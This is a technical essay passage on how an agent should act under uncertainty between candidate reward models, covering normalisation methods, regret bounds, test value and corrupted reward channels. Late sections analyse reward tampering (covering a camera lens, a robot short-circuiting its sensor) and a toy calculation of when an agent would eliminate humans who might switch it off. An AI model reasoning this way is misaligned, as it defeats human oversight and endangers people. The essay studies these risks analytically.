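Σ_i w_i (a_i V_i + b_i) = Σ_i (w_i a_i) V_i + a constant.

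The constants b_i add the same amount to every policy's score, so they don't affect which policy is chosen. The factors a_i multiply the credences. Doubling a candidate's range therefore has the same effect on the choice as doubling its credence relative to the others, so setting the bounds also sets the weights.

Adding the same constant to every policy's total value never changes which policy is best, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can, if the agent can end the episode early. An extra 1 per step, for example, gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

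The official bounds can also be much wider than the range the agent can reach. Suppose a candidate reward model is bounded between 0 and 1, but the best available policy scores 0.51 on it and the worst scores 0.50. At a credence of 0.9, this model can contribute a difference of at most 0.009 between policies. A rival with a credence of 0.1 and scores spanning the full range can contribute up to 0.1, so it decides any choice where its own scores differ widely.

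A reward function can contain large individual rewards even when the values of different policies span a tiny range. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, we could add to some reward function 99 for entering a certain room, −1 for each further step spent inside, and −100 for leaving. Whether the agent leaves or stays for ever, the later penalties have a discounted total of −99 at the moment of entry. The additions therefore cancel on every path that starts outside the room, and every policy keeps the value it had. This kind of change is called *potential shaping*. A designer who looked only at individual rewards would see numbers up to 100 and divide everything by 100 to fit the bounds, which would cut the candidate's influence a hundredfold because of additions that didn't affect any policy's value.

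Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make this precise. They wanted a measure of distance between two reward functions that shows how badly an agent can do on one by optimising the other. Their method first removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. It then rescales both functions to a standard size and measures the distance d between them. They prove that a constant U exists, for a given environment and measure, such that if π₂ is at least as good as π₁ on R₂, then

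V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max V₁ − min V₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The maximum and minimum are taken over all policies. A matching lower bound, with a different constant, shows that some pair of policies does lose an amount proportional to the same product. The worst loss at a given distance therefore scales with the attainable range. An older distance measure called EPIC has a bound that uses the raw size of the rewards instead of the range. Skalse and colleagues object that the raw size can be huge while the range is tiny, so such a bound may not rule out an agent losing everything it could have gained.

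They also tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of their own measure. Both versions used the same kind of rescaling, so the gap mostly reflects how they handle the first step, removing irrelevant differences. Rescaling also mattered, since pairing a rescaling method with a poorly matched way of measuring distance reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions.

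### Bounded steps, unbounded totals

Designers usually bound the reward per step, but the averaging objective uses the total over all steps. If each reward is at most 1 and the discount factor is γ, the discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The same factor appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If two reward functions never differ by more than ε on any step, a policy's values on the two differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies can involve that error twice, so a policy that is at least as good as another on one function can be worse on the other by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 2, which is twice the maximal reward for one step.

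Swamping can return when only the reward per step is bounded, because a candidate whose rewards continue for longer can have a larger total. Suppose each step is worth at most 1, with no discounting, and reward stops after 100 steps on one candidate and after 10,000 on another. The agent has a credence of 0.98 in the short candidate and 0.02 in the long one. If it must choose between a policy that earns the maximum on the short candidate and nothing on the long one, and a policy that does the reverse, the weighted averages are 98 and 200. The agent therefore chooses the policy that suits the less likely candidate.

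Multiplying each candidate's rewards by 1 − γ brings its total back under 1. When candidates have different discount factors, this correction also changes their relative weights at each step, so a designer can equalise the totals or the first-step weights, but not both. The first reward counts for 0.1 on a candidate with γ = 0.9, but only 0.01 on one with γ = 0.99. The second candidate therefore has a tenth of the first's influence at the start, although it has more later on.

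### Putting candidates on a common scale

When an agent has seen its rewards, the data fix their scale, because any candidate that predicts rewards ten times larger fits badly. But if the data consist only of a ranking of policies, a reward function and ten times that function fit equally well, because they rank every policy in the same way. Somebody then has to choose the scale, and methods for doing so are called *normalisation*.

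Consider a delivery robot with four policies and two candidates. On candidate A, reward tracks parcels delivered. On candidate B, it tracks customer ratings.

| Policy | Value on A | Value on B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the north corridor | 10 | 0 |
| Deliver by the south corridor | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Collect ratings | 0 | 100 |

Each method below divides candidate i's values by a number n_i, and the robot then maximises Σ_i w_i V_i(π)/n_i. μ_i is the unweighted average of V_i over the four policies.

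- Min-max: n_i = max V_i − min V_i.
- Mean-max: n_i = max V_i − μ_i.
- Min-mean: n_i = μ_i − min V_i.
- Variance: n_i = the standard deviation of V_i, which is the square root of the average of (V_i(π) − μ_i)².
- Mean difference: n_i = the average of |V_i(π) − V_i(π′)| over all ordered pairs of policies, including each policy with itself.

| Method | n for A | n for B | The robot collects ratings if its credence in B exceeds |
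|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Min-max | 10 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Mean-max | 5 | 75 | 0.60 |
| Min-mean | 5 | 25 | 0.33 |
| Variance | 5 | 43.3 | 0.46 |
| Mean difference | 5 | 37.5 | 0.43 |

All five methods prevent the crude swamping in the first row, but they still lead to different actions. At a credence of 0.45 in B, the robot delivers parcels under min-max, mean-max and variance, but collects ratings under min-mean and mean difference.

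Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of these numbers intuitively as the maximum utility you would give up to change who controls a decision. Min-max uses the amount you would give up to take the decision over from a nemesis who will choose whatever is worst for you. Mean-max uses the amount you would give up to take over from a random process, and min-mean uses the amount you would give up to replace the nemesis with that random process. Mean difference uses the amount you would give up to swap the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance doesn't fit this scheme because it depends on squared utilities.

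The framing makes it easier to see what each method holds equal, but it doesn't supply a common unit of reward. Taking over from a random process is worth 5 on candidate A and 75 on candidate B, each in its own units. The method treats these two amounts as equal by assumption.

### The case for variance

The most developed argument for one of these methods comes from moral philosophy, where the candidates are ethical theories instead of reward models but the mathematics is the same. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge methods by whether theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions, a principle of "equal say".

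They show that a scale can easily violate this principle. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If we set the two scales equal for a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice about population, even at a low credence, because the real world holds billions of people. Setting them equal for worlds of 10^100 people instead makes average utilitarianism determine almost every choice.

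They reject mean-max and min-mean because these treat a candidate and its sign-reversed version differently. In the robot example, reversing the sign of every value on candidate B changes its mean-max number from 75 to 25, which triples its influence even though the distances between its policies stay the same.

Their case against min-max is more surprising, because both theories in it are bounded. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Min-max sets the wrongness of a lie under absolutism equal to the whole utilitarian range. Saving a family covers a minute fraction of that range, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

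This is consistent with the bound at the start of this section, because the absolutist theory still moves the comparison by no more than its credence. Everyday stakes on the utilitarian theory are far smaller than that credence. A bound of 1 prevents swamping only in choices where the options differ by a fair part of the likelier candidates' ranges. Dividing by the standard deviation helps because nearly all options have similar values on the utilitarian theory, so its standard deviation is a small part of its range. Dividing by it therefore makes ordinary differences count for more.

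Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add two formal arguments. The first relies on the fact that a candidate has no influence on the choice if it gives every policy the same value. A candidate's values on n policies are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the candidates with no influence lie on a diagonal line. A candidate's influence can then be measured as its distance from that line. For candidate A, the nearest point on the line is (5, 5, 5, 5), at a distance of 10, which is twice its standard deviation. For candidate B, the distance is 86.6, also twice its standard deviation. This factor depends only on the number of policies, so candidates have equal influence only if their standard deviations are equal.

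This assumes straight-line distance. Adding up the differences along each coordinate instead gives a method that equalises the average deviation from the median, and taking only the largest difference gives min-max again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, though it has the advantage of treating all directions alike.

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. If we don't know how credence is spread over the candidates and we give one candidate slightly more, the chance that this changes the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference in their value on that candidate. Equalising this chance across candidates means equalising their mean difference. But the value of the change also matters, and on that candidate it equals the same difference. The chance multiplied by the value is therefore proportional to the squared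 difference, and equalising the average squared difference means equalising variance. The proof needs assumptions of ignorance, for example that no option is special in advance.

They tentatively conclude that variance is the best of the statistical methods, but they don't argue that one should normalise in the first place. Critics of equal say reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that some theories have higher stakes. For reward models, this objection is decisive when the data include the scale. In the example of the box and the camera, the agent was indifferent between work and the card at a credence of one third in the proximal model. Any of the five methods raises that figure to one half, because with only two policies each candidate reduces to a ranking of one above the other. The agent would then cover the lens less readily, which its designers might welcome,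 but the change would not be based on anything it knows about its reward. Equal say makes more sense when a designer has inferred the candidates from rankings and has no other source for the scale.

### What the scale depends on

Suppose the south corridor closes. The robot can still make the same deliveries through the north corridor, but only three policies remain, with values of 10, 0 and 0 on candidate A and 0, 0 and 100 on candidate B. Each candidate now gives one policy a positive value and the other two zero, so all five methods put the switching point at 0.50. Under mean difference, at a credence of 0.45 in B, the closure makes the robot switch from collecting ratings to delivering parcels. Of the five methods, only min-max is unaffected by duplicate policies.

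A designer can respond by giving the policies unequal weights, so that two near-identical corridors together count as one. As these weights, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's most basic prior over the options, meaning the probabilities held before any evidence. A person may have such a prior, but it's hard to say what it would be for all the policies that a neural network could represent.

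Min-max has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the extreme values. If we add a fifth policy, insulting every customer, with a value of 0 on A and −900 on B, B's range widens from 100 to 1000 and the switching point rises from 0.50 to 0.91, even though the robot would never choose that policy.

Mean-max also requires a definition of acting at random. For the robot, this could mean picking one of the four plans or sending random commands to the motors, and the two have very different average values. One fix is to replace the random policy with a lottery that picks a candidate with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, then follows that candidate's best policy. In the robot example, the lottery is worth 10w_A on candidate A and 100w_B on candidate B, so the numbers to divide by are 10w_B and 100w_A. Delivering parcels then scores w_A/w_B and collecting ratings scores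 w_B/w_A. The ratio of these scores is (w_A/w_B)², the square of the ratio under equal scaling. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, candidate A has 81 times the influence of B instead of 9 times.

Variance normalisation is sensitive to irrelevant distinctions. Suppose candidate A's reward depends only on the robot's weekday plan, and candidate B's only on its weekend plan. Now suppose the robot can see whether its weekday orders are in blue or black ink, which are equally likely and don't affect either reward. It can choose a separate weekday plan for each colour, so A's expected reward for a random policy is now the average over two independent plans. Its standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, which raises A's influence by 41%. The ranges don't change, so min-max normalisation isn't affected.

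All five methods go wrong when a candidate gives almost the same value to every policy. If the values are exactly equal, the methods would divide by zero, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave that candidate unnormalised and it has no influence. If the values differ by a billionth, normalisation stretches that difference until it counts as much as any other candidate's full range. With learned reward models, a difference that small could easily be an estimation error.

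The timing of the normalisation matters too. A *narrow* method rescales the candidates again for each decision, using only the options then available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind can go round in circles. Here is their example, with credences in brackets:

| Option | Candidate 1 (0.4) | Candidate 2 (0.3) | Candidate 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
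| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalisation makes every candidate's preference between them the same size, so the choice becomes a vote weighted by credence. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by the same margin, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. An agent that paid a small fee for each improvement could go round this cycle for as long as someone kept offering it the right pairs.

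A *broad* method rescales once, using the expected spread over all the decisions the agent might face. In this example, the averages become 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, which removes the circle. The method also allows stakes to be higher in some decisions than in others, but it requires knowing roughly where an option stands among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a procedure to follow, which is less helpful to someone who has to write the program.

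Rescaling only once also requires the designer to guess the range. Suppose candidate B's range equals the robot's number of customers, which is equally likely to be 1 or 99. The expected range is 50, so the designer divides by 50. The rescaled range is then either 0.02 or 1.98, which gives candidate B either almost no influence or about twice what the designer intended. Rescaling again once the number is known would restore a range of 1, but the robot could then abandon a plan even though its credences in A and B hadn't changed. Designers who transform reward-model scores before combining them in training also have to decide when to set the scale and what data to use.

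Even when the candidates are perfectly scaled, maximising their average can mean ignoring one of them completely. Suppose two candidates both run from 0 to 1, with credences of 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent must divide a resource between them. Giving a share x to the first scores 0.51x + 0.49(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1. The second candidate then gets nothing, with a regret of 1, although the agent thinks it almost as likely as the first. Such direct opposition is rare between reward functions picked arbitrarily. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance that runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking, and almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart. But two candidates that explain the same history aren't picked arbitrarily, and unless some available policy does well on both, the agent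 will have a large loss on at least one.

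## When one policy is near-optimal on every candidate

How much the agent can lose by not knowing which candidate is correct depends on the available policies. If one policy is near-optimal on every candidate, an agent that follows it loses little whichever candidate is correct. An agent that maximises the weighted average will often choose such a policy, but it can instead choose one that scores poorly on an unlikely candidate.

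We assume that every candidate's values lie between 0 and 1, and we write r_i(π) for the regret V_i* − V_i(π). Each result in the next two subsections follows in a few lines from the definitions of value, regret and credence, and needs no published theorem.

### Weighted regret equals the value of information

If the agent could learn for free which candidate is correct, it would follow the best policy for that candidate. Before hearing the answer, it would expect a return of Σ_i w_i V_i*. Without the answer, the most it can expect is Σ_i w_i V_i(π̄), where π̄ is the average-optimal policy. The value of perfect information is the difference:

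Σ_i w_i V_i* − Σ_i w_i V_i(π̄) = Σ_i w_i r_i(π̄).

The right-hand side is the agent's regret averaged over the candidates, weighted by credence. The first sum on the left is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest weighted average also has the lowest weighted regret. In the earlier table of three actions, action C had a regret of 0.3 on both candidates, and perfect information was worth 0.3.

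The identity determines only the credence-weighted average of the regrets. An average of 0.01 could come from a regret of 0.01 on every candidate, or from a regret of 1 on a candidate with a credence of 0.01 and zero on the others.

Now suppose that some policy π₀ has a regret of at most ε on every candidate. Then:

1. The weighted regret of π₀ is at most ε, because the credences sum to 1.
2. The weighted regret of π̄ is also at most ε, because no policy has a lower one.
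3. No term in the sum is negative, so w_i r_i(π̄) ≤ ε for each candidate. Dividing by the credence gives r_i(π̄) ≤ ε/w_i.
4. If the candidates on which π̄ has a regret of δ or more hold a total credence of W, they contribute at least Wδ to the sum. Therefore W ≤ ε/δ.

With ε = 0.001, for example, the agent loses at most 0.0025 on a candidate with a credence of 0.4. The candidates on which it loses 0.1 or more have a total credence of at most 0.01.

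The guarantee can be worthless for unlikely candidates. Suppose candidate 2 has a credence of 0.01, and a compromise policy has a regret of 0.011 on both candidates. A second policy has no regret on candidate 1 and a regret of 1 on candidate 2. Its weighted regret is 0.01, below the compromise's 0.011, so the agent chooses it and gets nothing on candidate 2. The bound for candidate 2 is 0.011/0.01 = 1.1, which rules nothing out because regret can't exceed 1. To guarantee anything for a candidate with a credence of one in a million, ε has to be below one in a million.

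### What declining a test implies

Suppose the agent can run a test that always identifies the correct candidate, and that running it reduces the return by at most c, whichever candidate is correct. Running the test and then following the best policy for the identified candidate is itself a policy, and its regret is at most c on every candidate. The steps above therefore apply with ε = c. If the agent skips the test, the policy it chooses instead must be at least as good on average, so its weighted regret is also at most c.

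If the test identifies the wrong candidate with probability at most η, acting on its result adds at most η to the expected loss, because no mistake can lose more than 1. The bound becomes c + η.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The robot can see the whole state of the world (the colour of every ball and the position of every bin) and still not know which arrangement earns the reward, but it can weigh a ball to help find out.

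Suppose, in an invented example, that the robot has 1,000 balls to sort, sorting them all correctly is worth 1, and finding out which metal is heavier takes as long as sorting one ball, so c = 0.001. If the robot assigns equal probability to the two answers, guessing has a weighted regret of 0.5, far more than c, so it should weigh the metals. If it assigns 99.95% probability to gold being heavier, guessing has a weighted regret of 0.0005, which is less than c, so it skips the test and will put every ball in the wrong bin if silver is actually heavier.

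So a test that sacrifices little reward limits the credence of the candidates on which the agent can still do disastrously, here to a tenth of a percent for a regret of 1. The agent can suffer a large weighted regret only if it has no good test or if the test sacrifices a large share of the reward it still hopes to collect.

Some tests damage what they measure. The same essay describes a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look at its work, but then the manipulators inside move chaotically and ruin the metal, so it can look only occasionally.

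For a class of problems where the agent can always estimate its reward by some experiment of limited expected length, the essay proves an upper bound on expected regret, averaged over the agent's credences. For a fixed problem and a discount factor γ close to 1, the bound is proportional to the cube root of

(τ + t)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)),

where t is the longest expected duration of an experiment and τ measures how much the agent's starting position can matter in the long run. Longer experiments raise the bound and longer horizons lower it. Going from a γ of 0.999 to 0.999999, which lengthens the horizon a thousandfold, reduces it by a factor of about eight. The theorem covers only problems in which the agent sees the full state, as the ball-sorting robot does. The essay leaves hidden states for later work.

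### Dividing a resource between two candidates

Without a test, the agent needs a policy that suits several candidates at once. Take a resource such as time or energy, with a share x going to candidate 1 and the remaining 1 − x to candidate 2, at credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The result depends on how quickly each candidate's value rises with its share. Consider three possibilities:

- Linear returns: a share s gives a value of s.
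- Square-root returns: a share s gives √s, so early gains are larger than later ones.
- Saturating returns: a share s gives 1 − exp(−20s), so a fifth of the resource already gives 0.98.

With linear returns, candidate 1 gets everything, as in the earlier split at credences of 0.51 and 0.49.

With square-root returns, the average is 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the maximum, the two weighted marginal returns are equal, so 0.6/(2√x) = 0.4/(2√(1 − x)). This gives √(1 − x)/√x = 2/3, so x = 9/13.

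With saturating returns, the same condition is 0.6 exp(−20x) = 0.4 exp(−20(1 − x)). Taking logarithms gives x = 1/2 + ln(0.6/0.4)/40, which is about 0.51.

| Returns | Share for candidate 1 | Value on candidate 1 | Value on candidate 2 | Value of perfect information | Value on candidate 2 if its credence were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Square root | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.000001 |
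| Saturating | 0.51 | 0.99996 | 0.99994 | 0.00004 | 0.95 |

Every value in this table lies between 0 and 1, so bounded rewards can't explain the differences between the rows. The bound stops a candidate from having more influence than its credence allows, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy will score above 0 on a candidate that the others outweigh.

Diminishing returns help the less likely candidate, but they may help very little, as the square-root row shows. Under square-root returns, the two values are always in the same ratio as the two credences, so a candidate with a credence of one in a million gets a value of about one in a million.

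Saturation explains the result in the last row. If candidate 2 has a credence of one in a million, the first 69% of the resource goes to candidate 1. After that, giving candidate 1 more would add so little value that even the tiny credence in candidate 2 outweighs it. The agent splits the remaining 31% equally, so candidate 2 gets about 15%. Candidate 2 gets nothing only when its credence is below about two in a billion.

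The general bound ε/w_i is very loose here. An even split has a regret of about 0.000045 on each candidate, and dividing that by the unlikely candidate's weight of one millionth gives a bound of 45. The agent's actual regret on that candidate is about 0.045. The steep early gains and flat later ones guarantee this low regret, which the existence of a good compromise alone would not.

Knowing that the rewards saturate is not enough to conclude that a compromise will be near-optimal, because saturation also has to happen early enough. If the formula is 1 − exp(−2s) instead, the best achievable value is about 0.86, and the agent gets 0.70 on candidate 1 and 0.55 on candidate 2, with regrets of 0.17 and 0.32.

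One policy can also be near-optimal on both candidates without saturation. If one candidate rewards a robot for its weekday deliveries and the other for its weekend deliveries, a single policy can maximise both rewards, even if the last parcel is worth as much as the first. Then ε is zero, and the bound gives zero regret on every candidate with positive credence.

### The shape of what is achievable

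Each policy has two values, one for each candidate, so we can plot it as a point. In the example of the box and the camera, working on the world (W) gives 0.6 on both models, hanging a card in front of the lens (K) gives 0.4 on the distal model and 1 on the proximal one, and doing nothing (I) gives 0.4 on both. The plot below shows these three points and a fourth, B, which comes up shortly.

```
value on the
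proximal model
 1.0 |      K                   B
 0.9 |      |    \
 0.8 |      |         \
 0.7 |      |              \
 0.6 |      |                   W
 0.5 |      |         /
 0.4 |      I
     +------+---------+---------+---
           0.4       0.5       0.6
              value on the distal model
```

The agent can also reach every point inside the triangle by randomising. Suppose that before it starts, it chooses policy π with probability λ and π′ otherwise. Its expected return on candidate i is then λV_i(π) + (1 − λ)V_i(π′). The same λ applies to every candidate, so the resulting point lies on the line segment between the points for π and π′. The agent can mix any two achievable points this way, so the achievable set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

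All points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, and the credences determine its slope. If you slide a ruler up and to the right across the drawing, keeping it at that slope, the last point of the triangle it touches is the average-optimal policy.

The ruler nearly always leaves a straight-edged shape at a corner. The edge from K to W falls by 0.4 over a horizontal distance of 0.2, a slope of −2, and the ruler has this slope when the distal model is exactly twice as likely as the proximal one. It leaves at W if the credence in the proximal model is just below one third, and at K if it is just above. A tiny change in credence can therefore switch the agent from working to covering the lens. Both policies have a weighted average of 0.6 at the crossing, so the switch gains the agent almost nothing on that measure, but its value on the distal model drops abruptly from 0.6 to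 0.4.

Dividing a resource with linear returns behaves the same way, and the touching point jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at equal credence. With square-root returns, the edge is a quarter circle, so the touching point moves gradually. With saturating returns, the edge bulges almost to the ideal corner (1, 1), and raising the credence in candidate 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 moves only about 0.2% of the resource.

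Randomising never raises the highest achievable average, because a mixture of two policies can't score above the better one. But it can reduce the largest regret. An agent that always works has a regret of 0.4 on the proximal model, and one that always hangs the card has a regret of 0.2 on the distal model. If the agent works with probability one third and hangs the card otherwise, its regret is about 0.133 on each model.

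The value of perfect information in this example also peaks at 0.133, when the credence in the proximal model is one third. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the smallest achievable maximum regret equals the maximum value of perfect information over all credences, provided there are finitely many candidates and the achievable set is closed and convex. So some policy is near-optimal on every candidate exactly when learning which candidate is correct would be worth little whatever the agent's credences. For the three ways of dividing a resource, this shared value is 0.5, 0.29 and 0.00005.

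An agent that is 99.9% sure of one candidate has little to gain from asking which is correct, even if the other candidate calls for the opposite behaviour. So the answer can be worth little at the agent's present credences without any one policy being near-optimal on every candidate.

### When the box and the camera conflict

The triangle leaves out a policy that an intelligent agent would surely consider. A card stays up once hung, so the agent can spend one step hanging it and then go back to work on the world, with the camera reading 1 the whole time. Over 1,000 steps, this policy averages 0.5998 on the distal model and 1 on the proximal model, which is practically the same as point B.

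B solves the problem only if the agent keeps giving significant weight to both models after it hangs the card. To do so, it must treat the number it receives as evidence about its reward, not as the reward itself.

While both models remain possible, B beats honest work whenever the credence in the proximal model is above about 0.05%. The designers would lose their reading of the box almost immediately but keep 99.9% of the work, so in this version the two numbers barely conflict.

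Cohen's argument for a conflict is about what happens after the card is in front of the camera. On Hear This Idea, a host suggests that the agent could seal itself in and show the camera pieces of paper. Cohen asks in reply what happens if a comet comes. People treat spending energy as bad in itself, but it's unclear how anyone would build that into an agent. If more energy raises the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the agent will use it, though people would like to keep some of that energy for growing food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for food.

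For an agent that believes only the proximal model, this follows, because any gain is better than none. An agent that averages over both models would compare the gain with what it gives up on the other one. Here is a toy calculation. A share x of all energy goes to protecting the camera, the chance of losing the signal is exp(−100x), and the value on the distal model equals the share left for everything else, 1 − x. With a credence of p in the proximal model, the agent maximises

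p(1 − exp(−100x)) + (1 − p)(1 − x),

which gives x = ln(100p/(1 − p))/100. At p = 0.5, it spends about 5% of the energy on the camera. At p = 0.999, it spends about 12%. Only when the agent rules out the distal model altogether does it take everything. In this model, a credence of one in a thousand in what the designers meant preserves 88% of the energy.

This is not very reassuring. The factor of 100 is invented, and a smaller one would give the camera a larger share. The calculation also includes only threats such as comets, which the agent can guard against without harming anybody. People are a threat to the camera too, since they may take the card down or switch the agent off.

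Suppose that if people are left free to interfere, the agent loses the signal for good with probability q, and that getting rid of them would reduce the distal value by D. The averaging agent gets rid of them if pq > (1 − p)D, where p is its credence in the proximal model. With p = 0.9 and D = 1, it does so at q = 0.3 but not at q = 0.05. The proximal and distal rewards stay compatible only if the agent can protect the camera from people easily and without hurting them, or if its credence in the distal model is high enough. In the article The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. Whether that extends to an agent that never gives up the distal model depends on q, D and p, none of which anyone has measured.

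Cohen relies on compatibility in a related case. Asked about two equally advanced agents with different sources of reward, he expects them to cooperate, because most of what either would build is useful to both. A single comet defence, for example, would protect both agents' cameras. He also expects them to leave people out of the arrangement. When a host asks about giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other, Cohen compares the result to two people shooting basketballs at the same basket from opposite sides, where everyone has to hope that the balls collide in the air every time. No shared project can satisfy both agents, because one's goal is a reward of 1 and the other's is to make that same reward 0.

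### Candidates that are exact opposites

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem about that last case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies agents whose displayed reward may differ from the true one. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any error is possible, the shower reading may be wrong and the robot should be baking cakes, but it may also be that the cake reading is wrong and the shower reading is right.

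Suppose a reward function R, with rewards between 0 and 1, is a candidate. Then 1 − R is also a candidate, paired with a different pattern of sensor errors that produces the same display. The two cannot be told apart from any history, so a policy behaves identically under both. The two rewards add up to 1 on every step, so with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that scores v on R scores 1 − v on 1 − R.

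Let M be the best achievable value on R and m the worst. The best achievable value on 1 − R is then 1 − m. The policy's two regrets are

M − v on R, and (1 − m) − (1 − v) = v − m on 1 − R.

The agent's regrets on the two candidates add up to M − m, so whatever it does, at least one of them is half the attainable range, (M − m)/2, or more. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the environment with the largest range and conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

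Unless the two credences are equal, an agent that maximises the average loses more than half the range on one of the candidates. If w is the credence in R, the agent's objective is wv + (1 − w)(1 − v) = (2w − 1)v + (1 − w). When w is even slightly above one half, the agent maximises v and loses the entire range on 1 − R. In the drawing, the pairs all lie on a line with a slope of −1, which never comes near the ideal corner.

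*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a two-state version, in which one candidate rewards the agent for being in the first state and the other for being in the second. Alternating between the states gives the best worst-case result, and it loses half the attainable value on each candidate. The loss can be larger with more candidates. With ten states and ten candidates, each rewarding a different state, a policy's ten values add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.1 or less. If the agent could always have stayed in the state that candidate rewards, the policy loses at least 90% of the attainable value on it.

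Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a candidate and its exact opposite both arise whenever a machine tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Behaviour depends on the person's goals and on how well the person pursues them, so somebody who wants R and plans sensibly behaves exactly like somebody who wants −R and always plans in the worst possible way. With rewards between −1 and 1, −R replaces 1 − R as the opposite of R, and the half-regret result still holds.

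Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second, perverse one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the sensible explanation into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one inside the planner, so the program barely gets longer. Other explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short, and for that reason they call these results semi-formal.

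The data don't change the ratio of credences between R and −R, and simplicity changes it only a little. If the perverse explanation needs three more bits, a standard simplicity prior makes it one eighth as likely as the sensible one. The averaging agent would then act on R and lose the full range on −R, and most people would think the resulting weighted loss far too pessimistic. They are more confident in R because they assume from the outset that other people aren't perfectly self-defeating. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption and argue that it has to come from outside the observations. Once a designer supplies it, −R loses its credence and the theorem matters much less in practice.

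### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

Two candidates can imply opposite choices of action even when they assign the same value to every state. In the earlier example from *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, there are three states, worth 1/2, 0 and 1, which all look the same to the agent. The agent starts in the first state and has two actions. On one hypothesis, the plus action always leads to the state worth 1 and the minus action to the state worth 0. On the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

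Both hypotheses contain the same reward function and differ only in the effects they assign to the actions. Since the agent can't observe those effects, it might as well treat the hypotheses as exactly opposite claims about which action yields reward.

With equal credences and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the truth would collect a total of 1/2 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. Without that knowledge, every policy has an expected total of 5. Dividing these totals by ten puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where the value of perfect information is 0.45, half the attainable range of 0.05 to 0.95. The agent can't reduce its expected loss at all, even though the rewards are bounded and nothing in this world is irreversible.

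The essay proposes to solve this by restricting what may count as a reward. If a reward function depends only on features of the world that make some observable difference, some experiment can give an unbiased estimate of it. This restriction excludes the example by definition, but it doesn't help an agent that really cares about something undetectable.

Everitt and colleagues construct a less extreme case, in which the agent observes a lot but still can't rule out disaster. It can move between any two of n risky states in one step and stay in any of them as long as it likes. At least half of these states are worth 1/2 or more, and at most two display a false reward. The agent visits them all and then settles in the state with the highest expected true reward, as an average-maximiser should.

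But another candidate also fits everything the agent has seen. Under that candidate, the chosen state has the lowest possible true reward, 1/n, and the state with the lowest displayed reward has a true reward of 1. The agent's regret is then 1 − 1/n on every step, or 0.9 with ten states. In the worst case, the agent does no better than one that always picks the state with the highest displayed reward.

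That result describes the worst case, regardless of how likely the bad candidate is. If the agent gives that candidate a credence of 0.01 after exploring, the candidate adds only 0.009 to the weighted regret. An agent can therefore be near-optimal on average and still have near-maximal regret on some candidate it hasn't ruled out, as the bound ε/w_i allows.

Everitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent learning about a state's reward only while it is in that state, which leaves it no other source to check a false reading against. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. If the first shows 0 and the second shows 1, three of the four possible reward functions remain open. If each state instead shows the rewards of both, and both show 0 for the first and 1 for the second, only one reward function remains possible, because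 any other would mean that both states were wrong.

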